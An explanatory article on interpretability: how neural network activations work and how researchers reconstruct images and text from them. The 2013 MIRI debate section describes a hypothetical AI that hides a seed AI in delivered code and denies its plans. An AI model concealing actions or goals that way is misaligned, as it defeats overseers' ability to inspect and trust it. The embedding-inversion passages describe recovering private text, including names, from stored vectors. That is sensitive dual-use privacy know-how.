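# Can a neural network's thoughts be read from its activations?

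## The numbers inside a network and what it means to read them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many intermediate lists. Image recognisers, strong chess programs and chatbots all rely on such networks. An automatic procedure called training runs the network on a huge number of examples and adjusts its internal numbers slightly each time, until the outputs are good enough to be useful. Nobody writes the rules the network follows or decides what the intermediate lists should stand for.

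Engineers call the numbers in those lists activations. In a large network, each layer's list has roughly ten thousand activations, and whatever the network has computed about its input must be in such lists, since it has nowhere else to store it. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to read them. They want to find out, for instance, whether a chatbot that gave a wrong answer had the right one available, without relying on what the chatbot says. "Thinking" is a loose name for what the numbers represent and what the network does with them, and the question doesn't depend on whether networks are conscious.

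### From an input to lists of numbers

A network takes in only numbers, so an image must first be converted to numbers. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), a grant-maker's notes from talks with three machine learning researchers, gives the example of a greyscale picture 64 pixels high and 64 wide, which becomes a list of 4,096 brightness values. The list then goes through a series of layers made up of units, or "neurons", each of which produces a single number called its activation. The unit calculates its activation by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the products, and applying a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectifier, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

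Suppose a layer has two units and receives the numbers 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 as input. If the first unit has the weights 1, −2 and 0.5, its sum is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, which the rectifier leaves unchanged. If the second has the weights −1, 1 and 0.2, its sum is −0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.5, which the rectifier changes to 0. The layer's activation vector for this input is therefore (0.65, 0). In general, if x is the list of inputs, W is the table of weights and f is the non-linear function, the activation vector is h = f(Wx), and h becomes the input of the next layer. Real layers usually also add a constant to each sum. Without f, two layers in a row would be equivalent to multiplying by a single combined table, so stacking layers would gain nothing.

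Weights and activations are both numbers, and newcomers often confuse them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations exist only while the network is processing an input, and they change with each one. Studying what a network has learned in general therefore means examining its weights, while studying how it processes a particular photograph or sentence means examining its activations.

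Today's chatbots use a design called the transformer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up each token's row of numbers in a table. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026), a guide for lay readers, prints the start of the row for "dog" in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019: 0.06, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, −0.04. The row has 1,595 more numbers. That row, adjusted for the token's position in the text, is the starting value of a vector at that position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes a correction, and adds it to the vector.

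In each layer, the attention mechanism brings in information from earlier positions, and the rest of the layer works on each position separately. The word "dog" starts with the same vector in "hot dog" and "guard dog", but the two vectors become different in later layers because attention brings in information from a different preceding word. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

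### Where "ten thousand" comes from

The figure fits GPT-3, the 2020 model that OpenAI later developed into the first ChatGPT. Its residual stream is 12,288 numbers wide. According to IBM, the model consists of a lookup table with 50,257 rows and 12,288 columns, followed by 576 grids of weights in repeating groups of six. Each group is one layer, which makes 96 layers. Four of the six grids are squares, 12,288 on a side, and the other two are four times as large, so a layer holds 12 × 12,288² weights, or about 1.81 billion. The 96 layers hold 174 billion weights and the lookup table adds another 0.6 billion, which gives GPT-3's well-known total of about 175 billion. The number 12,288 is not special in itself, and IBM guesses that OpenAI could not afford anything wider. GPT-3 is now a historical example, but the width of a large model is still on the order of ten thousand.

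One such vector is a very small part of what the network holds, because there is a separate vector after each layer for each token. A text of 1,000 tokens, a page or two, produces 12,288 × 96 × 1,000 numbers, or about 1.18 billion. Each layer also produces a temporary list for each token, four times as wide as the stream, and these lists add about 4.7 billion more.

Much of this is repetition, because each layer only adds to the stream and the vectors before and after it tend to be similar. Still, a researcher who inspects one vector sees only one of 96,000 combinations of layer and token. Information missing from the vector at the last token may be stored a few tokens earlier, where attention in a later layer can retrieve it. Failing to find something in a single vector is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

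### Why the raw list is no use to a person

Suppose someone runs a language model on two sentences that both end in "bank" and prints the first six of the 12,288 numbers at that word in a middle layer. The values here are invented.

| Text | First six activations |
|---|---|
| She paid in the cheque at the bank | 0.41, −1.27, 0.03, 2.10, −0.66, 0.18 |
| She moored the boat at the bank | 0.38, −1.31, 0.85, 2.04, −0.12, 0.18 |

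The third and fifth numbers differ noticeably and the others hardly at all. The third might have to do with water, but it might equally have to do with boats, the sound of the sentence, or nothing that has a name in English. Adding another 12,282 columns would not help, because none of them is labeled with what it represents.

Training didn't require each column in GPT-3's table to stand for a single trait, and no column measures how animal-like a word is. IBM's guide explains the idea with an imaginary census-taker who asks the word "dog" to rate itself for "animalness", "foodness" and other traits, with one column per trait, as a table designed by people might have. In GPT-3's table, animal words share a pattern across columns, tending to be high in some and low in others, so a single number means very little on its own. Because patterns can overlap, a network may store many more properties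 than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust individual columns. Suppose a network stores two activations, a = 3 and b = 1, and its next layer computes 2a + b = 7. A second network could instead store p = a + b = 4 and q = a − b = 2, and its next layer could compute 1.5p + 0.5q, which equals 2a + b for every a and b. The two networks behave identically, but one stores (3, 1) and the other stores (4, 2). The choice of columns does matter where a non-linear function acts on each unit separately. The residual stream is mostly free of that constraint, so its columns are largely an accident of training.

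With very small networks, one can avoid these difficulties by drawing the activations. Open Philanthropy's notes mention that Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had studied networks "thin" enough to picture at every layer. If a layer has two units, each input can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, and one can watch the layers bend the sheet until the dots for cats and dogs lie on different sides of a line. Nobody can draw a vector with 12,288 dimensions this way, so a person has to convert it into something people understand, such as a picture, a list of named properties or a sentence, and then consider how much the conversion added.

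### Hinton's picture of a thought

The idea that such a vector might be a thought, and that one could look at it, owes a lot to Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field. In the WNYC Studios interview *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he contrasted two models of intelligence. In the older, symbolic model, a mind stores facts as sentences in a tidied-up language and applies rules to derive new ones. In his own model, the brain has "great big patterns of activity" instead of stored sentences. He calls these patterns vectors, and they act on one another.

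If that is right, asking what a network is thinking cannot mean looking for a stored sentence. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, offered another way to put the question. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with 784 pixels at the bottom, two layers of 500 units above them, and 2,000 units at the top, alongside ten more for the labels 0 to 9. Unusually, the network ran in both directions. It turned an image into a high-level state on the way up, and on the way down it turned the states of the upper layer of 500 units into pixel probabilities, which make up an image, as the University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies* describes.

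In one demonstration, Hinton and colleagues fed the network random dots, held one label unit on (the one for 4, say), and let the top layers repeatedly update each other. Every 20 rounds, they passed the current state down through the network to produce an image of what it "has in mind". They added that they did not intend the word "mind" as a metaphor. In their view, a mental state is the state of a hypothetical outside world in which the internal representation would be an accurate perception. For example, someone who hallucinates a spider on the wall has nothing spider-shaped in their head, and the natural way to describe their condition is to describe a wall with a spider on it. The generated digit describes the network's state in the same way.

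The definition is attractive because it interprets the whole list of numbers at once, through something outside the network, so we don't need to know what each number stands for. It also underlies attempts to generate inputs that match a given activation vector. But it was easy to apply to the 2006 network, whose designers had trained the downward connections along with the rest, so the network itself could produce the image. An ordinary image classifier has no downward path, and neither does a language model in this sense. Someone has to build one, and their choices then affect the pictures. The 2006 network was also much smaller, with about 1.7 million weights, a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-3. And the definition suits perception better than other kinds of thought. A state that represents a 4 corresponds to a scene, but it is less obvious what scene corresponds to a state that holds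 a half-formed plan or a tentative prediction that the next word will be a verb.

### An argument from 2013

Before much more capable machines existed, people already disagreed about whether anyone would be able to read their insides. In October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, met with three outsiders to discuss its strategy. In the transcript (MIRI, 2014), the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees at length with Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and now the chief executive of Anthropic, and with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science.

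Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for computer code to run a facility that would help cure malaria. The code works, but it also contains the seed of another, smaller AI, which the first AI did not think worth mentioning. Amodei answered that the extra AI would be dangerous only if the "tools for printing out internal state" were unclear or missed it. Yudkowsky replied that the state might be too hard to understand, with the relevant part labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator" rather than "seed AI". Amodei said the printout would also include the AI's own predictions. At some point, its predictions of what would happen with the extra AI would diverge from its predictions without it, so he would be surprised if nobody caught the problem. Yudkowsky agreed that people might catch it that way, unless somebody had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead because they believed this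 was safer. He later said that a goal picked at random from the millions such a machine had pursued that day would be gibberish, and that its English translation would run to five pages because every concept in it would need explaining.

They also applied the point to a real system, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky said it played well using nothing like Kasparov's reasoning. Amodei thought Deep Blue's reasoning was still fairly transparent, because one could look at the tree of moves it had searched and summarise which move it rated best, which replies it gave most weight and how it would answer them. Yudkowsky granted this "to some extent", and added that if safe AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency had proved much easier too. Amodei called that the linchpin of the debate.

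In the agreed summary from MIRI (2014), Amodei and Steinhardt think it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI, while Yudkowsky thinks a program's state is often opaque at first and becomes partly transparent only later.

The chess example is weaker than it looks. Deep Blue's tree is readable because programmers designed every branch to stand for a sequence of moves, and a trained network has no such structure. Yudkowsky was right at least about the order of events, since people got large networks to work first and looked for meaning in the activations afterwards. Amodei has since written, in a passage that IBM quotes, that outsiders are "often surprised and alarmed to learn" how little developers understand of their own systems. None of this settles the important part of the disagreement, which was about how far patient work can get.

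### Encoded, used, pursued

Suppose a neural network takes in a chess position and outputs a move for White, and a black bishop is attacking White's queen. The claim "The network knows that its queen is in danger" can mean at least three things, which require very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the state encodes the threat, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations. To test this, a researcher might collect activation vectors from 10,000 positions, label each one by whether the queen is under attack, and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the vector. If the probe is right on 97 percent of new positions, where always answering "no attack" would be right on 70 percent, then the activations contain the information. This result is modest because the board already contained the information, and a network that only copied the board would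 pass some tests of this kind. A probe could probably also recover the number of pieces on dark squares, which may have no influence on the move. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

A stronger claim is that the network uses information about the threat to choose its move. Correlations can't establish this, so the researcher has to intervene, for example by editing the activations so that the probe detects no attack while the bishop stays where it is. If the network now leaves its queen to be taken, the edited activations were probably influencing its choice of move. If it still saves the queen, either it chooses moves some other way or the edit missed a second copy of the information. Clumsy edits can also break a network, so a changed move is better evidence if it is the specific one the researcher predicted.

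The claim that the network pursues the queen's safety is stronger still. The network might use the information but have only a reflex, such as moving the queen whenever something attacks it. If it were pursuing the queen's safety, it would use different means in different positions. It would retreat in one, block the bishop's line in another, and decline a free pawn if taking it left the queen trapped two moves later. If the network gives up the queen when doing so forces checkmate, it was not pursuing the queen's safety for its own sake, however reliably it had protected the queen until then, and was more likely pursuing a win. No single activation vector could distinguish between these two interpretations, because they differ only in what the network would do in other positions.

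Yudkowsky came close to the same distinction in 2013. In the MIRI transcript, he imagines an AI that is asked about the sky in 20 years and predicts that tiny machines will have consumed the Earth. Amodei replies that one would reject such a plan. Yudkowsky's imagined AI denies that it is a plan and says it only expects to be involved in the causes. We could read the prediction perfectly and still not know whether to believe this denial.

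## Generating images that match an activation vector

Applying Hinton's definition to an image network means finding pictures that would put the network into a given state. More than one picture almost always would, so researchers have to study the whole set.

### The set of matching inputs

Let f be the part of a network that turns an input x into the activation vector at some layer, and let h be a vector recorded at that layer. The matching inputs for h are the inputs x for which f(x) = h. Researchers rarely hit h exactly, so they accept any x whose vector lies within a small distance of h. The choice of that distance matters a lot for text. *Readout Representation* (2025) instead defines the set as the inputs that minimise the difference between f(x) and h. This definition still gives an answer when no input produces h, as may happen after someone has edited the vector by hand.

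For example, an image might have three pixels, x1, x2 and x3, whose brightness can't be negative, and a layer might have two units, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x3. If the recorded vector is (3, 1), the matching images are those whose first two pixels add up to 3 and whose third is 1, such as (0, 3, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 1). The vector therefore fixes the third pixel and the sum of the first two, but not the first two individually. Someone looking through a few samples would immediately see that the third pixel stays the same, but could easily miss that the first two always add up to 3.

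A rectified unit gives an equation for the pixels when its activation is positive but only an inequality when it is zero, so a zero can leave more images that match. Suppose we add a third unit, h3 = max(0, x1 − x2). If h3 is 3, we have two equations for the first two pixels, and the only match is (3, 0, 1). If h3 is 0, we learn only that x1 is no larger than x2, so (0, 3, 1), (1, 2, 1) and many others still match.

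The imbalance is large in real networks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, takes in colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and its last layer has 1,000 units. A thousand equations can't determine 154,587 unknowns, so a vector that has one matching image normally has a vast number of others.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, state the rule that the vector encodes whatever all such samples share, and not what varies greatly between them. Differences between samples are the safer evidence, because two matching images with different background colours prove that the vector doesn't fix the background colour. If ten samples all have a blue background, the vector may still not fix the colour, since an eleventh might be red or the sampling method might produce only blue ones.

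The negative half also reaches further than it seems to. In a network where everything passes through the layer in question, two matching inputs look identical to all later layers, which therefore can't respond to any difference between them. Matching inputs can thus rule out that the rest of the network uses a property, even though they can't establish that it does. (This doesn't carry over to a single vector in a language model, since later layers can also draw on other token positions.)

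### Searching pixel by pixel

The most direct way to find a matching image is to start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the vector comes out right. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, looked for the image x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖f(x) − h‖² / ‖h‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's vector and the target, divided by the target's squared length. R(x), weighted by λ, is a penalty that grows when pixels stray from the usual range of brightness or when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. This penalty is a simple prior, an assumption about which inputs are natural.

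The search uses gradient descent, which changes each pixel in whichever direction reduces the total. Suppose the search in the two-unit example starts at (1, 1, 1), with no penalty. That image's vector is (2, 1), so the first unit is 1 too low. Raising either of the first two pixels reduces the error equally, and a step that adds 0.5 to each gives (1.5, 1.5, 1), which matches the target vector. The same step from (0, 2, 1) gives (0.5, 2.5, 1), which also matches. Different starting noise therefore gives different samples from the set of matching images.

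Mahendran and Vedaldi did this for every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 photographs it had not been trained on. They measured the remaining error as a percentage of the typical distance between two photographs' vectors. It rarely exceeded 20 percent, and it averaged 8.5 percent at the last layer. For the convolutional layers, which make up the first three quarters of the network, the generated images looked close to the original photographs but grew fuzzier with depth. For the last few layers, the images were arrangements of familiar parts. Those generated from a photograph of a flamingo showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes, so the vectors from those layers evidently did not specify how many flamingos there were or where they stood.

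Cutting the penalty's weight to a hundredth of its value at the last layer improved the match, reducing the average error from 8.5 to 5.3 percent, but the pictures then hardly resembled natural images. The penalty was therefore part of the reason the flamingos were recognisable.

### Decoders and average images

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) replaced the search with a second network, called a decoder. They ran AlexNet on a large collection of photographs, recorded the vectors, and trained the decoder to predict each photograph from its vector, minimizing the squared error. Training takes a long time, but afterwards the decoder produces an image in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

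A decoder trained to minimise squared error returns the average of all the natural images that could have produced the vector, weighted by how common they are. Suppose that in natural three-pixel images exactly one of the first two pixels is ever lit. For the vector (3, 1) the candidates are then (0, 3, 1) and (3, 0, 1), and if they are equally common the decoder returns (1.5, 1.5, 1), a blurred image that never occurs in nature. The blur shows which parts of the image the vector leaves undetermined, but the decoder returns only one image per vector, so it doesn't show the alternatives.

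Dosovitskiy and Brox could recover colours and the rough positions of objects even from AlexNet's last layers, and to some extent from its final class probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the same depth showed neither. The most likely explanation is that Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search returns any image that matches the vector, however odd, while Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, trained on photographs, returns what is typical among the photographs that match. Colour can be fairly predictable among those photographs even if the vector alone allows almost any colour.

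They also trained AlexNet's weights to help the decoder. Reconstructions from deep layers became much better, so layers of that size can hold far more detail. The original AlexNet had discarded that detail because its training rewarded only correct labels.

### Generators, and exciting a single unit

To get sharp pictures instead of averages, researchers turned to generators, networks that convert a short code into a realistic image. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator trained to make pictures that would resemble the original photograph, produce similar activations, and be classified as real by a second network trained to detect generated pictures. They then searched over the generator's code instead of over pixels. This kept out most of the noise, because the search could only return pictures the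 generator could produce.

Nguyen and colleagues used this to find the picture that most strongly activates one unit, which people often confuse with matching a vector. Maximising one unit shows what that unit responds to in general. In a layer of 4,096 units, it leaves the other 4,095 activations unconstrained, and it doesn't describe the network's state for any particular input. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) note in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* that photographs seldom activate a unit so strongly, so the resulting picture may not be typical of what the unit responds to in practice.

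Their alternative lies between the two. The "inverse set" of a unit contains every natural-looking image that gives the unit an activation in a chosen range, say 50 to 60. They drew 500 images from such a set by searching for codes whose pictures stay in the range while differing from one another as much as possible. For AlexNet's "volcano" unit, the samples included lava flowing through water with no visible volcano. Other researchers had labelled one unit in an earlier layer a face detector. Its samples were mostly human faces between 170 and 200 and furry dog faces between 260 and 300, so a search for the maximum activation would have found only the high end of this scale.

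Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán also looked for images in two inverse sets at once, such as those of the "monastery" and "toilet seat" units. Doing this for every unit in a layer, with a narrow range around each recorded activation, would give the set of inputs that match the whole vector. One or two units constrain the images only weakly, and the variety of the samples depends on the sampling method. Nguyen (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, had already made samples more varied by adding a prior on the code, but Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's volcano pictures varied even more, with an average distance between samples of 5.58 against 4.82. An analyst using the older sampler would have concluded that the unit responds to a narrower range of images than it does.

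Activation atlases, which Chris Olah and colleagues introduced in 2019, extend the idea from one vector to a whole layer. To make an atlas, researchers collect vectors from a very large number of images and arrange them on a flat map so that similar vectors lie close together. They then divide the map into small squares, average the vectors in each square, and generate a picture for each average. Each picture has to push the activations in the direction of the average but need not produce activations equal to it, so an atlas is better for surveying what a layer can represent than for reading one state.

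### Diffusion models conditioned on the vector

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Bordes and colleagues trained one that also receives an activation vector at every step, so that the final image fits the vector. Different starting noise produces a different image, so a user can generate any number of images for the same vector of 2,048 numbers.

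To check the match, the researchers fed each generated image back into the network under study and ranked real photographs by how close their vectors were to the generated image's vector. For DINO, a network that learned from photographs without labels, the photograph that had supplied the original vector ranked first almost every time (a mean rank of 1.00). For a network trained to predict labels, the mean rank was 5.65, so its generated images matched less well.

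Networks like DINO learn to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same photograph, such as a crop, a greyscale version or one with shifted colours. Bordes and colleagues found that the vectors still record such changes, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. When the team turned a photograph grey, the images generated from its vector turned grey too. The generated images also changed with the size of the object and the colours of the background. Only the output of a small extra network on top, which engineers normally discard after training, was insensitive to these changes.

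Another of their experiments comes close to what Hinton had in mind. They made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog, designed to mislead a classifier while still looking like a dog to a person. When they generated images from the label-trained network's vector for the altered photograph, the samples were lions. The images revealed that the network was in a state that normally goes with lions, an error that the photograph alone could not have shown.

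Later methods build on existing large image generators. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) adds a trainable branch to such a generator and feeds it the last feature map of an image classifier. A feature map is a grid with a vector for each part of the picture. In ResNet50, an older classifier used in the study, the grid is 7 by 7 with 2,048 numbers at each point. Classifiers usually average the grid into a single vector before choosing a label. Images generated from the full grid received the same top label as the originals in 63 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the classifier. For images generated from the averaged vector, the figure was only 18 to 23 percent.

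Neukirch and colleagues conclude that averaged vectors are too coarse for many purposes, but those samples are poor evidence for this. The classifier computes its label from the averaged vector, so an image that matched the vector would always get the same label. The success rate was only around 20 percent, so most of the samples did not match the vector and can't be used to show what it leaves out.

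Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, reconstruct images from the activations of current vision networks, including ConvNeXt, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Some cameras and phones run the first layers of a network and send only the activations to a server, partly to protect privacy, and Perera and colleagues want to recover the picture from those activations. Their method first predicts an average image in compressed form, and estimates how uncertain each part is and which neighbouring values vary together. It uses these estimates to draw a random starting point, which a second network, also given the activations, moves step by step towards a realistic image.

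They trained it on about 68,000 images and tested it on 4,474. CLIP, an image recogniser not used in the process, gave the recovered picture the same label as the original about 80 percent of the time for all five networks. The pictures also usually produced activations close to the target. The cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for unrelated ones, was 0.04 for DINOv3 and 0.05 for ConvNeXt. For Swin it was 0.59, and no method they tried got below 0.56, although the Swin pictures resembled the originals about as closely as the others did. Samples therefore need to be fed back into the network as a check, because a picture can look right to people and still produce activations far from the target.

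### Detail that comes from the prior

A generator trained on millions of photographs can draw a convincing dog from very little information. The fur and the lawn behind it may then come from the generator, in which case they are not evidence of what the vector encodes.

An image generator can add details that the features don't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted older, hand-designed image features computed from greyscale pictures, so the features held no colour information. Their decoder still made the grass green and the sky blue. Its colours were often right, though it left people grey when it had no basis for a guess and occasionally chose a wrong colour. Perera and colleagues state that the generator has to supply whatever the features leave undetermined. When they heavily compressed ConvNeXt features before inverting them, the squared pixel error grew about two and a half times.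 A standard measure of how far a batch of images departs from real photographs, where lower is better, rose from 4.2 to 10.3. That is not much worse than the 8.7 that Neukirch and colleagues' method scored with intact features. The pictures still looked like photographs, so a viewer would notice little wrong, but they showed the right thing less often.

A generator can invent details that the vector doesn't specify, but generating several images from the same vector exposes much of this invention. If the vector doesn't fix the breed of a dog, for example, a good generator should draw different breeds. Earlier decoders returned only one image per vector, so they couldn't show this variation, and any method that returns a single image still has the same weakness.

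Neither this check nor the feedback check would reveal that the green of the grass came from the generator's prior. The grass would be green in every sample because the generator has learned that grass is green, and every sample would match the vector because the features don't depend on colour. Detecting this requires recolouring the grass purple and running the network again. If the vector barely changes, the colour came from the prior. Bordes and colleagues' greyscale test instead changes the original photograph and checks whether the samples change with it.

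Researchers can also change the prior. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a paper about reconstructing what people saw from recordings of their brain activity, inverts features in three ways: by adjusting pixels directly, through a generator never trained on images, and through a diffusion model trained on a great many. A shape that appears with all three methods is unlikely to be an artifact of the diffusion model.

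These tests help address the objection, but few people run all of them on each picture they publish. A single realistic image, without other samples or a check on its activations, is poor evidence about any of its details.

### Matching images that nobody recognises

Removing the prior causes the opposite problem. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated matching inputs without a naturalness penalty and asked people what they saw. They called these inputs "model metamers", after a term from vision science for stimuli that differ physically but that an observer can't tell apart.

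They began with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, knife and truck. For each photograph and each of several layers, they started from random noise and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent to match the photograph's activations at that layer. They kept the resulting image, called a metamer, only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's more closely than those of a million randomly chosen pairs of images matched each other. Online participants then saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and picked one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time, while people recognised at least 89 percent of the unaltered photographs.

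Metamers from early layers looked much like the original, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance for the deepest layers. This held for all ten standard image classifiers in the main experiments, and networks trained without labels did about as badly. Many of the metamers from late layers look like coloured static. Two speech recognition networks gave the same result with sounds, where listeners had to choose among 793 words. The activations generally correlated almost perfectly with the target, and the small differences in match didn't predict which metamers people recognised, so poor matching doesn't explain the results.

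This is awkward for Hinton's definition, under which a state means whatever world would produce it. The state produced by a photograph of a bear would also mean an immense variety of static, which makes up most of the matching inputs. Feather and colleagues therefore think priors hide the problem. They tried Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty, which made metamers easier to recognise, but still much harder than photographs.

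The best reply is that if we know the input was a photograph, we can ignore every matching input that isn't one, such as static. Given the vector h, the probability that x was the input is proportional to how common x is among the inputs the network receives if x matches h, and zero otherwise. Static is extremely rare among photographs, so it gets almost no weight. On this view, we are asking which natural images would leave the network in this state, so the prior is part of the question. Neukirch and colleagues' results suggest that the answer isn't peculiar to one network. SwinV2, a quite different classifier, gave images they generated from ResNet50's feature maps the same top label as the original in 65 percent of cases, and ResNet50 itself did so in 63 percent.

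The metamers, by contrast, are mostly specific to one network. Other networks, like people, usually failed to recognise them, and the ones they did recognise were largely those that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that, besides the differences its task requires it to ignore, each network ignores others by accident of its training. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that an image matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable. The accidents differ between networks, so matching several at once leaves less room for differences that only one of them ignores.

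Some of these accidents are avoidable. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images slightly altered to mislead it, improved people's recognition of its metamers more than the smoothness penalty did. People still recognized late-layer metamers less well than photographs. Feather and colleagues point out that giving people only 16 options inflates recognition scores, since they can often guess the category of a badly distorted picture.

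The argument from natural images holds as long as the inputs are natural, which they are not when someone is trying to fool the network. In the case of the dog photograph that produced lions, a person who had only the vector and trusted the prior would have been wrong about the photograph but right about the network's state. That mistake is acceptable if the aim is to learn what the state represents, but much less so if the aim is to learn what was in front of the camera. The generated picture does not show whether the input was natural.

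## Recovering text from an activation vector

Mahendran and Vedaldi could use gradient descent to search for a matching image because a pixel's value can change by a tiny amount. Text tokens are discrete, so a language model's input can contain "cat" or "cap" but nothing in between, and gradient descent can't adjust the text directly.

One way around this is to search over the rows of numbers that a language model looks up for each token, since those numbers can be changed smoothly. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) did this in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They took GPT-2's last-layer vectors at every position of a ten-token prompt and recovered the tokens from left to right. For each position, they adjusted a made-up row until GPT-2 produced nearly the recorded vector, then tried the real tokens with the nearest rows. Trying up to 2,000 tokens per position recovered 66.9 percent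 of the prompts exactly. Trying up to 10,000, with twice as many search steps, recovered 97.5 percent. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose rows lie close to those of many other tokens, so the search often ended near the right token without picking it.

### Guessing the text and correcting it

Another approach is to train a second language model to write the text from the vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues did this for text embeddings in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Companies often store embeddings with outside services, assuming that nobody can turn them back into text.

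Vec2Text starts with a guess that a trained model makes from the text's embedding alone. It then computes the guess's own embedding and gives a second model the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them. The second model writes a corrected guess, and the cycle repeats. For passages of 32 tokens, the first guess never matched the original exactly. After 50 rounds, with several candidate texts kept at each round, 92 percent of the reconstructions were exact matches. The method also recovered 89 percent of the full names in a set of clinical notes.

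With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 60.9 percent for 32-token passages to 8 percent for passages of about 81 tokens. The embeddings of the longer reconstructions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Passages with different wording can therefore have almost the same embedding. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings cut the reconstruction score to 13 percent of its former value, while search quality fell by only 2 percent. Much of the exact wording evidently depends on very small differences between vectors.

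Elaasar and Lopes (2026, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*) applied Vec2Text to newer commercial models, using only five rounds and keeping one candidate. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4 percent of short health-related prompts, ignoring capital letters, and 24.5 percent of general ones. They suspect stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" help. If so, part of the success comes from a prior about what people usually ask, much as an image decoder can make grass green without any evidence of colour.

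### InversionView

Vec2Text returns one text, so it doesn't show which details the vector leaves undetermined. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) instead sample many inputs that produce nearly the same vector and look for what they have in common. They count an input x as matching if D(f(x), z) ≤ ε, where f(x) is its vector, z is the recorded vector, D measures distance and ε is the tolerance. In most of their studies, D was the straight-line distance between the two vectors divided by the length of z, and ε was 0.1.

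Because nobody can list every possible input, Huang and colleagues train a language model to reconstruct text from its activation vector, z, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder for images. The model is trained to return the exact original text, so they make its word choices more random and add noise to z to get more varied samples. They then run each sample through the original network and measure how far its activation is from z, so they can tell good matches from poor ones.

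The decoder could still miss a whole group of matching inputs, which would make the vector seem more specific than it is. In the arithmetic study described next, Huang and colleagues checked eight vectors against all 810,000 possible inputs. They found no close match that the decoder was very unlikely to generate.

They had trained a small transformer, with a residual stream only 32 numbers wide, to add three-digit numbers. One of its inputs was "550+737=". Attention in each layer has several parallel parts, called heads, each of which brings in its own information from earlier positions. These are some of the decoder's samples for the output of one first-layer head at the equals sign:

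| Distance from the recorded vector | Sampled sum | Hundreds digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 539 + 709 | 5 and 7 |
| 0.000 | 560 + 794 | 5 and 7 |
| 0.009 | 710 + 571 | 7 and 5 |
| 0.073 | 570 + 691 | 5 and 6 |
| 0.102 | 805 + 507 | 8 and 5 |
| 0.126 | 179 + 501 | 1 and 5 |

The closest samples all have the original hundreds digits, but their tens and ones digits vary freely, so the head has brought in little besides the hundreds digits. Swapping the two digits moves the vector by only 0.009, which makes sense for a network that adds, because their order doesn't affect the sum. Changing the 7 to a 6 moves it further.

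Huang and colleagues did the same for the other three heads in the layer. Two together also brought in the hundreds digits, and the third brought in the tens digits. In the vector that combines all four heads, the matching samples shared the exact hundreds digits, but only whether the tens digits produced a carry. This determines the first digit of the answer unless the tens digits add up to 9, in which case the first digit can also depend on the ones digits. For example, 258 + 341 is 599, but 258 + 345 is 603. The samples showed no reliable trace of the ones digits, so the network should make mistakes on sums like these.

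All of its mistakes were on such sums. It got about 80 percent of these sums right, compared with 98 percent of all sums. Huang and colleagues also swapped in activations from other sums, which confirmed the route the digits took through the network. The pattern of errors is the more striking evidence, because a plausible explanation made up to fit the samples probably wouldn't have predicted it.

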